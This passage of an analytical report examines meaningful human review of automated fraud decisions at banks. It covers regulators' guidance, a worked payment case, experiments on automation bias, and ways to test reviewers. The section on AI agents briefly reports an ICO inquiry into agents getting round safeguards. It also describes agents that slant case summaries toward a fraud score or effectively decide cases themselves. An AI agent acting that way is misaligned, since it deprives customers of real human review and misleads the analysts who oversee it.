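| Time | Enough for the kind of decision, with no fixed figure | Not on the list | Enough for every decision assigned to the person |
| No penalty for disagreeing | No punishment for mistakes | Not on the list | No pressure, no quota on disagreement, no harm to those who disagree |

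The ICO says that its list is not exhaustive and that involvement must be active. But the list omits workload and pressure, the two conditions that a busy fraud team is most likely to fail to meet. A UK bank would be wise to adopt them from the Dutch and Spanish texts.

### Five working conditions for a fraud team

A reviewer's authority depends on the software as much as on the job description. The Dutch draft describes a manager who sees that a monitoring system has linked an alert to the wrong employee but has never learned how to change it. A fraud analyst is in a similar position if they can release a payment but must ask another department to restore the login that the same score disabled. The analyst also needs more choices than "fraud" and "not fraud", since the best decision may be to release the rent payment and hold everything else.

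A competent reviewer can decide the case without the model and knows how the model tends to go wrong. For a score of 0.83, the reviewer knows that about one in six such payments is legitimate, and that a customer's replacement phone can look just like a thief's phone. The reviewer also knows which groups of honest customers the model flags too often. Few people are expert in both fraud and statistics, but the Dutch authority suggests that a team can share the work when one person can't cover it all.

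Evidence beyond the score matters because a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs will mostly repeat the model's reasoning. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the examples of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary sum look alarming and an address field left empty because the person lives at a protected address. It warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which facts matter. Contact with the person is often the best evidence. In the Amsterdam Uber case, it distinguished the one driver whose account closure plausibly involved a real human decision.

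The AEPD calculates that someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day has to read about 21 pages a minute. Fraud files are shorter, but the same kind of calculation shows whether a daily target leaves time for phone calls. Suppose a case takes four minutes to read and one in five also needs a 16-minute call. The average is then 7.2 minutes per case, so an analyst can finish 62 cases in seven and a half hours. If the bank expects 90, the analyst will have to skip most of the calls.

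The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, recommends a maximum workload per shift in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). This limit protects the quality of each review, whereas a daily minimum, which the Dutch authority tells firms to look out for, reduces it.

Staff who have formal authority to overrule an algorithm may not use it if they fear blame. When Polish job centres introduced a profiling algorithm, the staff handbook said that the system recorded every correction, and the Dutch draft reports that staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment. Fraud analysts face a similar pressure, because a loss from a fraudulent payment they release is traced back to them, while usually nobody finds out if they refuse an honest one. The bank can't give up recording overrides, but it can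 require the same written reason for agreeing with the model as for disagreeing, so that tired analysts don't agree just to avoid extra typing.

For decisions with legal or other serious effects, the EDPS wants more than one person to check the case independently, and a set way to resolve disagreements. That seems excessive for one suspended transfer but reasonable for an account closure or a freeze that has lasted several days. The second reviewer should not see the first one's conclusion before reaching their own. Reviewers should also be able to halt the whole system, without reprisal, when they suspect a general fault. For example, an analyst who sees that the system has flagged 40 honest customers who work for the same employer on payday shouldn't have to clear them one at a time.

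### The €1,800 on an analyst's screen

Suppose the bank now suspends suspicious ordinary transfers, as the new payment rules will require, and the customer ordered the deposit at 1:10 a.m. on a Tuesday. An analyst opens the case at 9 a.m. The payment is due at the end of Wednesday, so the analyst has time to ask questions.

The analyst should see the order and the account history before the score. People tend to hold on to the first piece of information they get, and the Dutch authority warns that a label such as "potential fraudster", or a score in red, can shape the rest of the review. The EDPS, however, wants screens to show how confident the system is. The bank can follow both if the score appears only after the analyst has noted a provisional view. This doesn't fully remove the model's influence, because the analyst still knows that it flagged the case. The Dutch draft therefore suggests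 adding some randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select.

The analyst looks for signs that a thief has taken over the account, checking whether anyone changed the customer's phone number or email address last week and how the customer registered the new phone. The analyst also checks whether another bank has reported the payee's account and whether the payee's name matched.

Then the analyst calls the customer, using contact details that the bank held before the new phone appeared. Asking whether the customer ordered the payment will expose a thief but not a scam. The analyst learns more by asking how the customer found the flat, whether they have been inside it, who let them in, and whether anyone told them what to say if the bank called. The analyst also asks for the tenancy agreement and compares the landlord's name with the payee's. Criminals can forge an agreement, so a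 visit to the flat is stronger evidence.

A rough calculation shows how much the customer's answers can change the probability of fraud. At a score of 0.83, the odds of fraud are 0.83 to 0.17, or about 4.9 to 1. Suppose that 60% of honest customers could describe a visit and produce a matching agreement, but only 3% of fraudulent cases would pass the same test. An honest customer is then 20 times as likely to pass as a fraudulent one, so a pass cuts the odds to about 0.24 to 1 and the probability of fraud to about 0.20.

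Executing the payment would now cost €353 on average. If a wrongful refusal cost €200, the average used earlier, refusing would cost only about €161 and would still be cheaper. But the analyst has also learned that the customer would lose a flat if the payment were wrongly refused. If that harm is worth at least as much as the payment, refusing costs more than €1,400 on average, and the bank should execute the payment. The call has changed both the probability of fraud and the estimate of harm, and the model had no information about the harm. If a one-in-five chance of fraud still seems too high, the analyst has until Wednesday evening to check who owns the flat.

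| What the analyst finds | Decision | What else has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has visited the flat and the agreement names the payee | Execute | Register the phone as the customer's own |
| The customer ordered the payment but has never seen the flat, and the "landlord" is pressing for money | Keep the suspension, explain the risk, and refuse if the suspicion stands | Warn the payee's bank |
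| The customer did not order the payment | Refuse | Block the login and issue new credentials |
| Nobody can reach the customer | Keep trying, then decide on the other evidence before the deadline | Leave a message with a direct way to reply |

The ICO wants firms to record how the person took part in the decision. A useful entry for this case might read: "Called 09.20 on number held since 2021. Customer viewed flat on Saturday with current tenant. Agreement names payee. Model score 0.83 reflects new phone and new payee, both explained. Released 09.41." A later reader could not tell from "Reviewed, OK" alone whether the analyst had considered anything.

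### Case files prepared by AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a series of steps with little supervision. In a fraud team, it could collect the account history, search for earlier alerts, summarise the case and recommend an outcome before the analyst opens the file. None of the three regulators' texts deals with this arrangement directly. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents in October 2026, and that its director of technology regulation said an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports that the firm remains responsible for personal data when the technology acts on its own.

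The Dutch draft is the best starting point because it distinguishes an algorithm that supplies information from one that supplies a finished outcome. A person who checks only a finished outcome has less influence, though a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful. An agent that puts the last six months of payments on one page just saves the analyst time. But if it writes "consistent with account takeover, recommend refusal", it has already made the judgment, and an analyst who agrees after half a minute has added very little.

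A less obvious problem with summaries is that the agent chooses which facts to include. If it is given the score of 0.83 at the start, it may collect the details that fit fraud and leave out the regular rent payments that suggest a tenant moving house. Its agreement with the model is then not independent evidence. The bank can reduce this problem by keeping the score out of the agent's instructions, requiring it to link each statement to the original record, and asking it for the best innocent explanation as well as the suspicious one.

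Some of the work should stay with the analyst. The analyst should open the records that the decision depends on and read the customer's own words, even if an agent asked the questions. The analyst should also notice what is missing from the file, decide whether the customer's account is believable, and weigh the harm of a wrong decision. Without those steps, a bank would struggle to show that the analyst had considered the relevant facts.

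An agent that triages alerts can end up deciding them. If it closes an alert and the payment goes through, the customer loses only protection against a missed fraud. If it confirms a freeze without passing the case to a person, it has made a fully automated decision. Putting an urgent case at the bottom of a queue that nobody finishes can have the same effect. Heaton also reports that the ICO contacted several developers about agents getting round safeguards, which is a reason to let an agent read account records but not change them or move money.

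Agents could still improve reviews if analysts use the time saved to examine cases more thoroughly. In the earlier example, cutting the reading time from four minutes to one would let an analyst handle 107 cases a day and still make every necessary call. If the bank raised the target to 300 cases, the analyst would have 90 seconds for each and could call almost nobody.

### How a customer reaches a person

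Once software has refused an instant transfer, the customer's protection depends on being able to challenge the refusal. When firms announce a decision, the ICO wants them to explain how to challenge it. It also notes that people often give their side, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result together. One link in the refusal message, saying "Ask a person to look at this again", can cover all three. The customer shouldn't have to mention Article 22 or know that the decision was automated.

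In an April 2025 survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, carried out for the Dutch authority, 37% were unaware of the right to human intervention, while 89% knew that they could ask what an organisation does with their data (PPC Land, 2026). The share of all residents who are unaware of the right to human intervention may be higher, since the respondents were the 15% of a volunteer panel who answered a questionnaire about algorithms.

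In the same survey, 19% said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain it, and blocked accounts were among the consequences they described. Of this group, 44% complained to the organisation and 39% complained to nobody. Among those who complained to nobody, 31% didn't know they could complain and 27% didn't know where or how. The last two figures come from only about 110 people, and some of the decisions may not have been automated. Customers with a frozen account are also more likely to call than people turned down for a job. Still, a bank can't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its refusals were right.

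The person who answers a challenge must be able to reverse the decision. Many complaints teams check whether colleagues followed the procedure, which they usually did even when the alarm was false. The reviewer should instead decide whether the payment was fraudulent, using the original facts and whatever the customer has added. A UK duty to have a data protection complaints procedure was also due to take effect on 19 June 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2026). Firms may use their existing complaints systems to meet this duty and should record the date, the actions taken and the outcome, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office published guidance on addressing data protection complaints* (2026). A bank that uses its existing system needs to train its complaints staff to recognise a request for human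 intervention and pass it to someone who can reverse the decision.

UK firms must respond to a request without undue delay and within one month. They can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests, but must explain the extension within the first month. The EU's GDPR sets the same limits. These limits suit a request for a copy of one's data much better than a challenge to a stopped payment, where the duty to avoid undue delay matters more because a landlord, for example, won't hold a flat for a month while the bank reviews its decision. A bank could reasonably aim to answer before that day's last transfers go out if it has refused a payment, and within the hour if it has blocked a traveller's only card.

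### Money while the matter is open

The bank can't release the money whenever someone requests a review, because criminals can request one too, but it can limit what the customer loses in the meantime. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego, is suing Bank of America over roughly $50,000 that he has been unable to reach for a year and a half. Horn says that losing the account almost ruined his business. This is one side of a lawsuit, but a freeze of that length has long outlasted any emergency.

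India's central bank has proposed a more limited measure. Under the draft described in Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026), a bank would hold only the disputed sum and leave the rest of the account available. The customer would have 20 days to show that the transaction was legitimate, and the bank would have 10 days to examine the response. If the customer did not reply or the evidence was insufficient, the case would go to the police, who would have 30 days to obtain a formal order. Without one, the bank would have to release the money. The rules should apply from April 2027, following a direction from India's Supreme Court in August 2026.

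Suppose the landlord in the running case has €6,000 in an account, including the €1,800 deposit, and the landlord's bank suspects that the deposit came from a scam. A full freeze would stop the landlord's mortgage payment. Under the Indian approach, €4,200 would remain available, and the hold on the rest would last at most about 60 days unless the authorities took over. The time limit is the best part of the proposal, because it forces someone to justify continuing the hold.

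The proposal has weaknesses too. It requires customers to prove their innocence, and a customer who spends three weeks in hospital could come home to a police referral. The monitoring covers unusual transfers of 1,000 rupees (roughly €10) or more, so it could produce many holds. Holding only the disputed sum gives little relief when that sum is nearly all the customer has. It also wouldn't help if a thief had the customer's login, because all the money would be at risk. In that case, the bank should block the login and let the real customer use the account through a branch or a verified phone call.

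EU and UK banks should restrict only the activity they suspect and set an end date for the restriction. A person should have to give a new reason each time the bank wants to extend it.

### After the bank reverses its decision

When a refusal turns out to be a mistake, the customer still has to order the payment to the landlord again. Because it comes from the same new phone and goes to the same new payee, the model could well give it a similar score, and it would be stopped again. The analyst therefore needs to record an exception for that payee and amount. The exception should expire after a few days so that a criminal can't use it later.

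Compensation is harder to get. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. The CJEU has held that the damage need not be serious, but that a breach alone is not enough. A false alarm is not necessarily a breach, since even a lawful and well-calibrated system will stop some honest people. A customer who asked for a review on Tuesday, lost the flat on Thursday and heard nothing until Friday has a better claim, because a prompt review could have prevented the loss. Otherwise the customer has to rely on contract law or the bank's goodwill. A bank that refunds fees and pays for proven losses after a confirmed false alarm will also learn what its false alarms cost, which few threshold calculations include.

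If the bank has filed a fraud marker, it must also correct the shared database. Under the GDPR, a person can have inaccurate data corrected and can ask the firm to restrict its use while the firm checks it. The firm must tell those who received the data about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the bank only deletes its own entry, firms that have already copied the marker may still use it against the customer. The bank should ask the database operator which firms consulted the entry, and confirm the correction to the customer in writing so that the customer can show it to the next lender.

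The bank should then change the payment's label in its training data from fraudulent or unknown to legitimate. The EDPS recommends using affected people's responses to retrain or update the system, and the ICO treats frequent reversals as a sign that the system may be faulty. The bank should check the evidence before changing a label, because fraudsters could otherwise use false complaints to train the model to classify their payments as legitimate.

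Corrected labels come only from people who challenged a decision, and the Dutch survey found that people with weaker digital skills tended to know less about their rights. If those customers challenge decisions less often, more of their legitimate activity will stay labelled as fraud in the data, and the next model may flag people like them more often. The bank can correct for this by contacting a random sample of refused customers who never challenged the decision.

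## What experiments show about people who review model decisions

The analyst who phones the customer about the €1,800 has a good chance of finding out that the model was wrong. Laws that require human review are based on the assumption that reviewers often catch such mistakes, but few experiments have tested this in fraud detection. The best evidence comes from two studies of the same three professional analysts at one online retailer.

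### Three analysts, with and without a score

The retailer's model scores every purchase. Software approves the low scores and declines the high ones, and analysts decide the uncertain cases. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts 1,300 past purchases from this middle band. The researchers already knew which purchases were fraudulent. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the purchase data, such as the addresses and the card's history. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the other 900, they saw the score and an explanation listing the six facts that most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. Three standard methods each produced 300 of these explanations.

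The score cut the analysts' average time from 60 seconds to 45, but it also lowered their accuracy from 62% to 51%. The researchers had chosen the purchases so that half were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been about 50% accurate. With explanations added, accuracy was 57% to 60%, but chance could account for the improvement over the score alone.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). They used 500 purchases per condition, kept fraud at its actual share of 15%, and let the analysts escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They also tested placebo explanations, which listed random facts or plainly useless ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. This time the score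 raised accuracy from 77% to 82%. Explanations did not raise it further, and two of the three methods slowed the analysts down significantly.

| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: fraud caught | 2021: honest purchases refused | 2022: accuracy | 2022: fraud caught | 2022: honest purchases refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 77% | 49% | 19% |
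| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 82% | 49% | 12% |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% |
| Data, score and placebo explanation | – | – | – | 81–83% | 30–39% | about 10% |

The analysts decided about as well with placebo explanations as with real ones, even though they could tell that the placebos were poor and rated the information much lower. Real explanations mainly raised the confidence of the analysts, who felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of 27% to 36% with a real explanation. The drop in fraud caught, from 49% to about 40%, could be due to chance, because it amounts to seven or eight purchases out of the roughly 75 fraudulent ones in each condition.

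### Why the two studies disagree

Accuracy depends on how much fraud is in the sample. An analyst who approved everything would have scored 50% in 2021 and 85% in 2022, which is more than the real analysts scored in any condition. If the 2021 analysts had made errors at the same rates in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Analysts would then have been slightly more accurate with explanations than with data alone, and the paper's conclusion might have been more favorable to explanations.

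The score alone would still have come last, so the fraud share doesn't fully explain why the score hurt in one study and helped in the other. With the score in view, the analysts approved about 77% of a sample that was half fraud. They were used to mostly honest purchases and may have misjudged such an unnatural sample. The 2021 groups were also small. In both studies the analysts saw the data first, then the score and then the explanations, so practice or boredom could account for some of the differences. By 2022 they had also done the whole exercise before.

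The studies also use different measures of a good decision. Amarasinghe and colleagues mainly measured the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through mistakes. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase's value and a wrongful refusal as a loss of 0.8 times, because a refused customer might pay another way or come back later. The retailer lost 9.5% when analysts had data alone, 8.9% with the score and 9.7% to 11.6% with explanations, but none of these differences was statistically reliable. If honest and fraudulent purchases were of similar size, approving everything would have lost the retailer about 13%, more than it lost with analysts in any of these conditions.

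More important for honest customers, the score cut wrongful refusals from 19% of honest purchases to 12%, but it also cut escalations, in which a senior analyst may contact the customer, from 5.9% of purchases to 2.2%. Analysts felt surer with the score and asked for help less often. The effect of fewer escalations is unknown, because the researchers assumed that the senior analyst always decided correctly. They also assumed that each escalation took ten minutes, so fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per purchase.

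Both studies used purchases that the model classified with low confidence, but the retailer's software declined the €1,800 purchase automatically because its score was in the highest 3.2%. It is still unknown whether a fraud analyst will overturn a mistake that the model made with high confidence.

### Newer studies of fraud and money-laundering staff

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have moved on to AI systems that write case summaries, but they mostly measure staff opinions of the tools. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules that ran live for a month with three full-time analysts. It reports that the written summaries reduced the effort of sorting alerts and pointed to warning signs that the analysts might not normally monitor, but it had no comparison group for the analysts' judgment. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto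 Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals preferred a narrative explanation to a list of facts. Such ratings deserve little weight, since the retailer's analysts also had a higher opinion of the information when it came with explanations but did not make better decisions.

Bagashvili's master's thesis, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2025), comes closer to a proper experiment. In it, 52 anti-money-laundering staff at a Georgian bank did five tasks, such as tracing a company's owners, either with a chatbot or by hand. The thesis describes random assignment to two groups but analyses the results with tests meant for two measurements of the same person, so it is unclear what was compared. Bagashvili also did not plant errors in the chatbot's answers to see who would notice. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examines whether disagreement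 between an AI agent and a fraud model can identify the cases that need a person. This could help a bank route its cases, but it provides little evidence about what the person then does with them.

Because data were lacking, Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume how their simulated analysts would perform, including that they would wrongly refuse 3% of honest payments and stop 85% of account takeovers. The retailer's real analysts, when they could see the score, caught 49% of fraud and refused 12% of honest purchases. Their cases were harder than average, but a bank that plans its staffing around the 3% figure should first check it on its own team.

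### Automation bias among lenders and recruiters

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when the evidence contradicts it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most useful large study. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job, and earned money based on how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task.

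About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest received recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. They did not follow either system much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the results reflect aversion to algorithms more than automation bias.

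The recommendations still influenced the professionals' decisions. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women instead. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce nationality bias. So a group of reviewers can depart from a system's advice nearly half the time and still pass on its bias. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house group that published a summary of the work, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

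The professionals in this game played for small sums and could not question the applicants, whereas a real loan officer has more at stake and more information. A smaller experiment on simulated parole decisions was no more encouraging. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that 48 participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time when it gave no explanation and 57% of the time when it gave one about fairness, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

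Experts seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and had no knowledge of the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. This is encouraging for fraud teams, but thirteen studies are limited evidence.

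### What makes reviewers follow wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A bank controls some of these factors.

People rely less on a machine's wrong advice when they must commit to an answer before seeing it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). This is probably because they have already looked at the evidence and have their own view to compare with the advice.

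Explanations can make reviews worse when they persuade people without informing them. In a 2021 experiment described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. People and the AI together were no more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their logic, which is a concern for any bank whose AI agent writes the case file.

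*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (June 2026), offers an account of why the results are so mixed. In an online experiment, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, and some of them saw which facts had influenced each recommendation. People who found the system more transparent were directly less likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But transparency also made them trust the AI's competence more and feel that it carried more of the responsibility, and both led them to accept more wrong advice. Because of these opposite effects, an explanation may help in one setting and hurt in another. The task was low-stakes, and an analyst whose name is on the decision may hand over less of the responsibility.

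*Trusting the Tool* adds that an explanation is more useful when the reviewer can check it faster than they could solve the case alone. An analyst can easily confirm "new device", but that doesn't settle whether the payment is fraudulent. "The payee's account received six payments from strangers this week" directs the analyst to a record that might settle it.

Rare errors are harder to study and probably matter a great deal. Suppose 95 of every 100 account freezes are correct. A reviewer who confirms all of them will be right 95% of the time but will help none of the five customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen. The retailer's analysts kept approving purchases as if most were honest when half were not, which suggests that reviewers bring their usual expectations to a case. If they have found that the model is nearly always right, they have little reason to check carefully.

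There is no direct evidence on how time pressure affects fraud review. One of the retailer's analysts said the experiment was much less stressful than normal work because there were fewer purchases to review, so real teams may perform worse than the results suggest. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases instead of the usual 50 or so.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

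In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. Green argues that the policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms look safe to adopt, and that when an algorithm does harm, the blame falls on the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the error but had no say in choosing the system.

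Green is sceptical of each measure meant to make oversight meaningful. People who have the power to override a system may not use it well. American judges, for example, often override recommendations to release a defendant, and so detain more people. Explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. Automation bias has persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Green thinks Article 22 encourages firms to add a person who rubber-stamps the result. Green also thinks a right to review after the decision relies on people who have already been harmed to ask for one, when they may not know they have that right.

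Reviewers can face conflicting demands. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that they used their own discretion and saw a list of the tool's known problems. The score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences. A fraud analyst whose manager wants decisions to be both quick and independent is in much the same position.

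Green's second step seems right to me about fraud models even if the first is overstated.

If a model repeatedly and wrongly flags people who are moving house as thieves, an analyst who releases one deposit helps that customer, but the model will still block the next such customer's deposit. A bank that can point to its review team is under less pressure to fix the model.

There are good objections to the first step. The studies of experts doing familiar work found less automation bias than Green's general account suggests, and Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in one US county overrode many of an algorithm's errors. More importantly, reviewers in most of these experiments could not gather new information, whereas a fraud analyst can ring the customer. No experiment described here has measured how much that helps.

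Other researchers want to design oversight more carefully before judging it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework whose first step is to write down the task, its risks, the outcomes that matter and how much the AI does alone. A fraud team using it would at least have to state whether reviewers are there to catch missed fraud, to protect honest customers or both.

Green still wants algorithms supervised, but proposes shifting the burden of oversight from individuals to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, similarly argues that firms should test human oversight and not rely on it where the tests show that it fails.

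A bank can't copy this exactly. Publishing the details of a fraud model would help criminals, so the evidence would have to go to the board and the supervisor. If its reviewers do badly, the bank also can't remove human review, because EU law will require a person to take part in closing an account. It would have to improve the model or let it decide less. The Commission's experiment gives some support for improving the model, because removing gender from the inputs prevented a bias that warning the reviewers did not prevent.

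Testing reviewers is difficult, however. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that showing that a machine unduly influenced someone is hard without knowing the right decision. Lawyers and statisticians may disagree about what is fair, and people often never find out whether a refused payment was fraudulent.

### Designing the review

The evidence supports some measures much better than others.

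| Measure | What the evidence shows | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the case before seeing the score | Less reliance on wrong advice in general experiments | Fairly well, but untested on fraud analysts |
| Take lists of influential facts off the analyst's screen | Slower decisions, no better than with placebos | Moderately; one study of three analysts |
| Give explanations that the analyst can check quickly | Less over-reliance when checking is easy | Fairly well in general, untested in fraud |
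| Make the reviewer reflect in guided steps | Less over-reliance and better accuracy in a diabetes task | Weakly; a different field |
| Warn reviewers about the model's bias | They followed the biased system as often as the fair one | Poorly; a large experiment found no benefit |
| Tell reviewers how their decisions turned out | Fraud analysts and the Commission's participants both asked for it | Untested |
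| Contact the customer | Provides facts that the model lacked | Sound in principle, unmeasured |

The result on guided reflection comes from earlier work summarised in *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping.

Having analysts judge each case before they see the model's score would add little enough work to be worth trying. The retailer's analysts took 28 seconds longer per purchase without a score. For the 2,798 daily alerts in the earlier staffing example, that would add about 22 hours of work a day, or three more analysts. Most of the extra time went on escalations, and a bank may well want more of those. The bank could still use the score, which reduced wrongful refusals in the more realistic study, by showing it only after the analyst reaches a provisional view. Nobody has tested that sequence on fraud analysts, so a bank should introduce it for a random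 half of its cases and compare the results.

Giving analysts feedback takes more effort. The retailer's analysts said that in their normal work they regularly heard how they had done and which cases they had got wrong, but that they got no such feedback in the experiment. A bank that follows up a sample of refused customers can also pass the results to its analysts. Without those results, analysts will hear mainly about the frauds they released and will learn to refuse more.

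## Proving that reviewers can change the outcome

The GDPR makes firms responsible for demonstrating that they comply, so good reviewers don't help a bank in court if it can't show what they did. Uber lost a case in Amsterdam involving three drivers partly because it had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions. A bank has to show that its reviewers have the power to release a payment and that they use it when they should.

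Reviewers' power to change an outcome is fairly easy to demonstrate. An inspector can pick a case from a test queue and watch an analyst release the payment and restore the login without asking another department. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens lists questions that would suit this kind of visit, including how reviewers can go against the algorithm and whether they can disregard, add to or correct its data. It also repeats a warning from EU regulators that a firm can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", so an inspector would not be satisfied if analysts could release payments but never did.

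### Reading the override rate

The easiest figure to produce is the override rate, the share of flagged cases in which the reviewer overrules the model. In the earlier example of a day's alerts, the model flagged 2,798 payments, of which 1,998 were honest, so its precision was 28.6%. Reviewers who made no mistakes would release about 71% of the flagged payments. If they released only 2%, or 56 payments, at least 1,942 honest customers would still be refused. A 2% override rate strongly suggests rubber-stamping at that precision, but it is exactly what perfect reviewers would produce if the model's precision were 98%.

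The override rate is therefore unreadable without an estimate of precision, which the bank can get by following up a random sample of refused customers. Even then, a rate that matches the precision may be a coincidence. If *P* is the precision, *a* the share of false alarms that reviewers release and *b* the share of frauds they release, then

override rate = *a*(1 − *P*) + *bP*.

Very different values of *a* and *b* can produce the same rate.

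| Reviewers | Honest payments released (of 1,998) | Frauds released (of 800) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 1,998 | 0 | 71% |
| Release 71% of cases at random | 1,427 | 571 | 71% |
| Release 2%, all of them honest | 56 | 0 | 2% |

The overall release rate can also look healthy when reviewers neglect particular cases. In a case study from its recruitment inquiry, the ICO describes a manager who was trained to review every candidate's score but only glanced at the "red" candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. In a fraud team, the neglected cases would probably be the highest scores. If the scores are well calibrated, accurate reviewers should release about half the payments that score 0.50 and 17% of those that score 0.83. A release rate near zero for all payments above 0.80 would suggest that reviewers are neglecting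 them.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's early view that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. A reviewer who agrees with a very accurate model nearly every time can still meet that standard if there is evidence of the assessment. A minimum override rate would be a poor substitute for that evidence, since reviewers could reach it by releasing payments at random.

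### Planting cases with known answers

A bank can test its reviewers by adding cases with known answers to their ordinary queue. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. A fraud team could use old false alarms that customers later cleared up beyond doubt, with the names and account numbers changed. The reviewers would know that the bank adds test cases, but not which ones they are, and their decisions on those cases wouldn't move any money. A colleague has to play the customer on the phone, or the test will leave out the best source of new evidence.

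Suppose the bank plants 200 false alarms over a month and the reviewers release 150 of them, or 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 0.031. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 81%.

That result rules out reviewers just confirming whatever the model recommends, but it also means they refused a quarter of the honest customers in the test. The result doesn't show that they can recognise fraud, because someone who released everything would score 100%. The bank therefore needs to plant frauds as well. Suppose the reviewers wrongly release 40 of the 200 planted frauds, or 20%.

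The two results together predict an override rate of about 59% in the real queue, with reviewers releasing 75% of the 1,998 honest payments and 20% of the 800 frauds. If the actual rate is 2%, reviewers are treating planted cases differently, perhaps because they have learned to spot them. An actual rate near 59% would support the test, though it wouldn't prove that reviewers were releasing the same payments for the right reasons.

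Planted false alarms are probably easier than average, since somebody managed to clear them up. The interval is also valid only if the 200 results are independent. If 20 analysts review ten planted cases each, the 75% could come from 15 analysts who release every case and five who release none. A customer whose case goes to one of those five has no real chance of a different outcome. Ten cases are too few to judge an individual analyst fairly, because eight releases out of ten are compatible with a true release rate of about 44% to 97%.

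In its toolkit, the ICO asks firms to document the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. It is best to do this before the test, because the law sets no pass mark and a bank could otherwise choose one it has just met. If the target is 70%, releasing 150 of 200 planted cases doesn't show that reviewers meet it, because the confidence interval starts at 69%. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either way would take about 800 planted cases, or roughly 67 hours of work at five minutes each.

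### Blind second review

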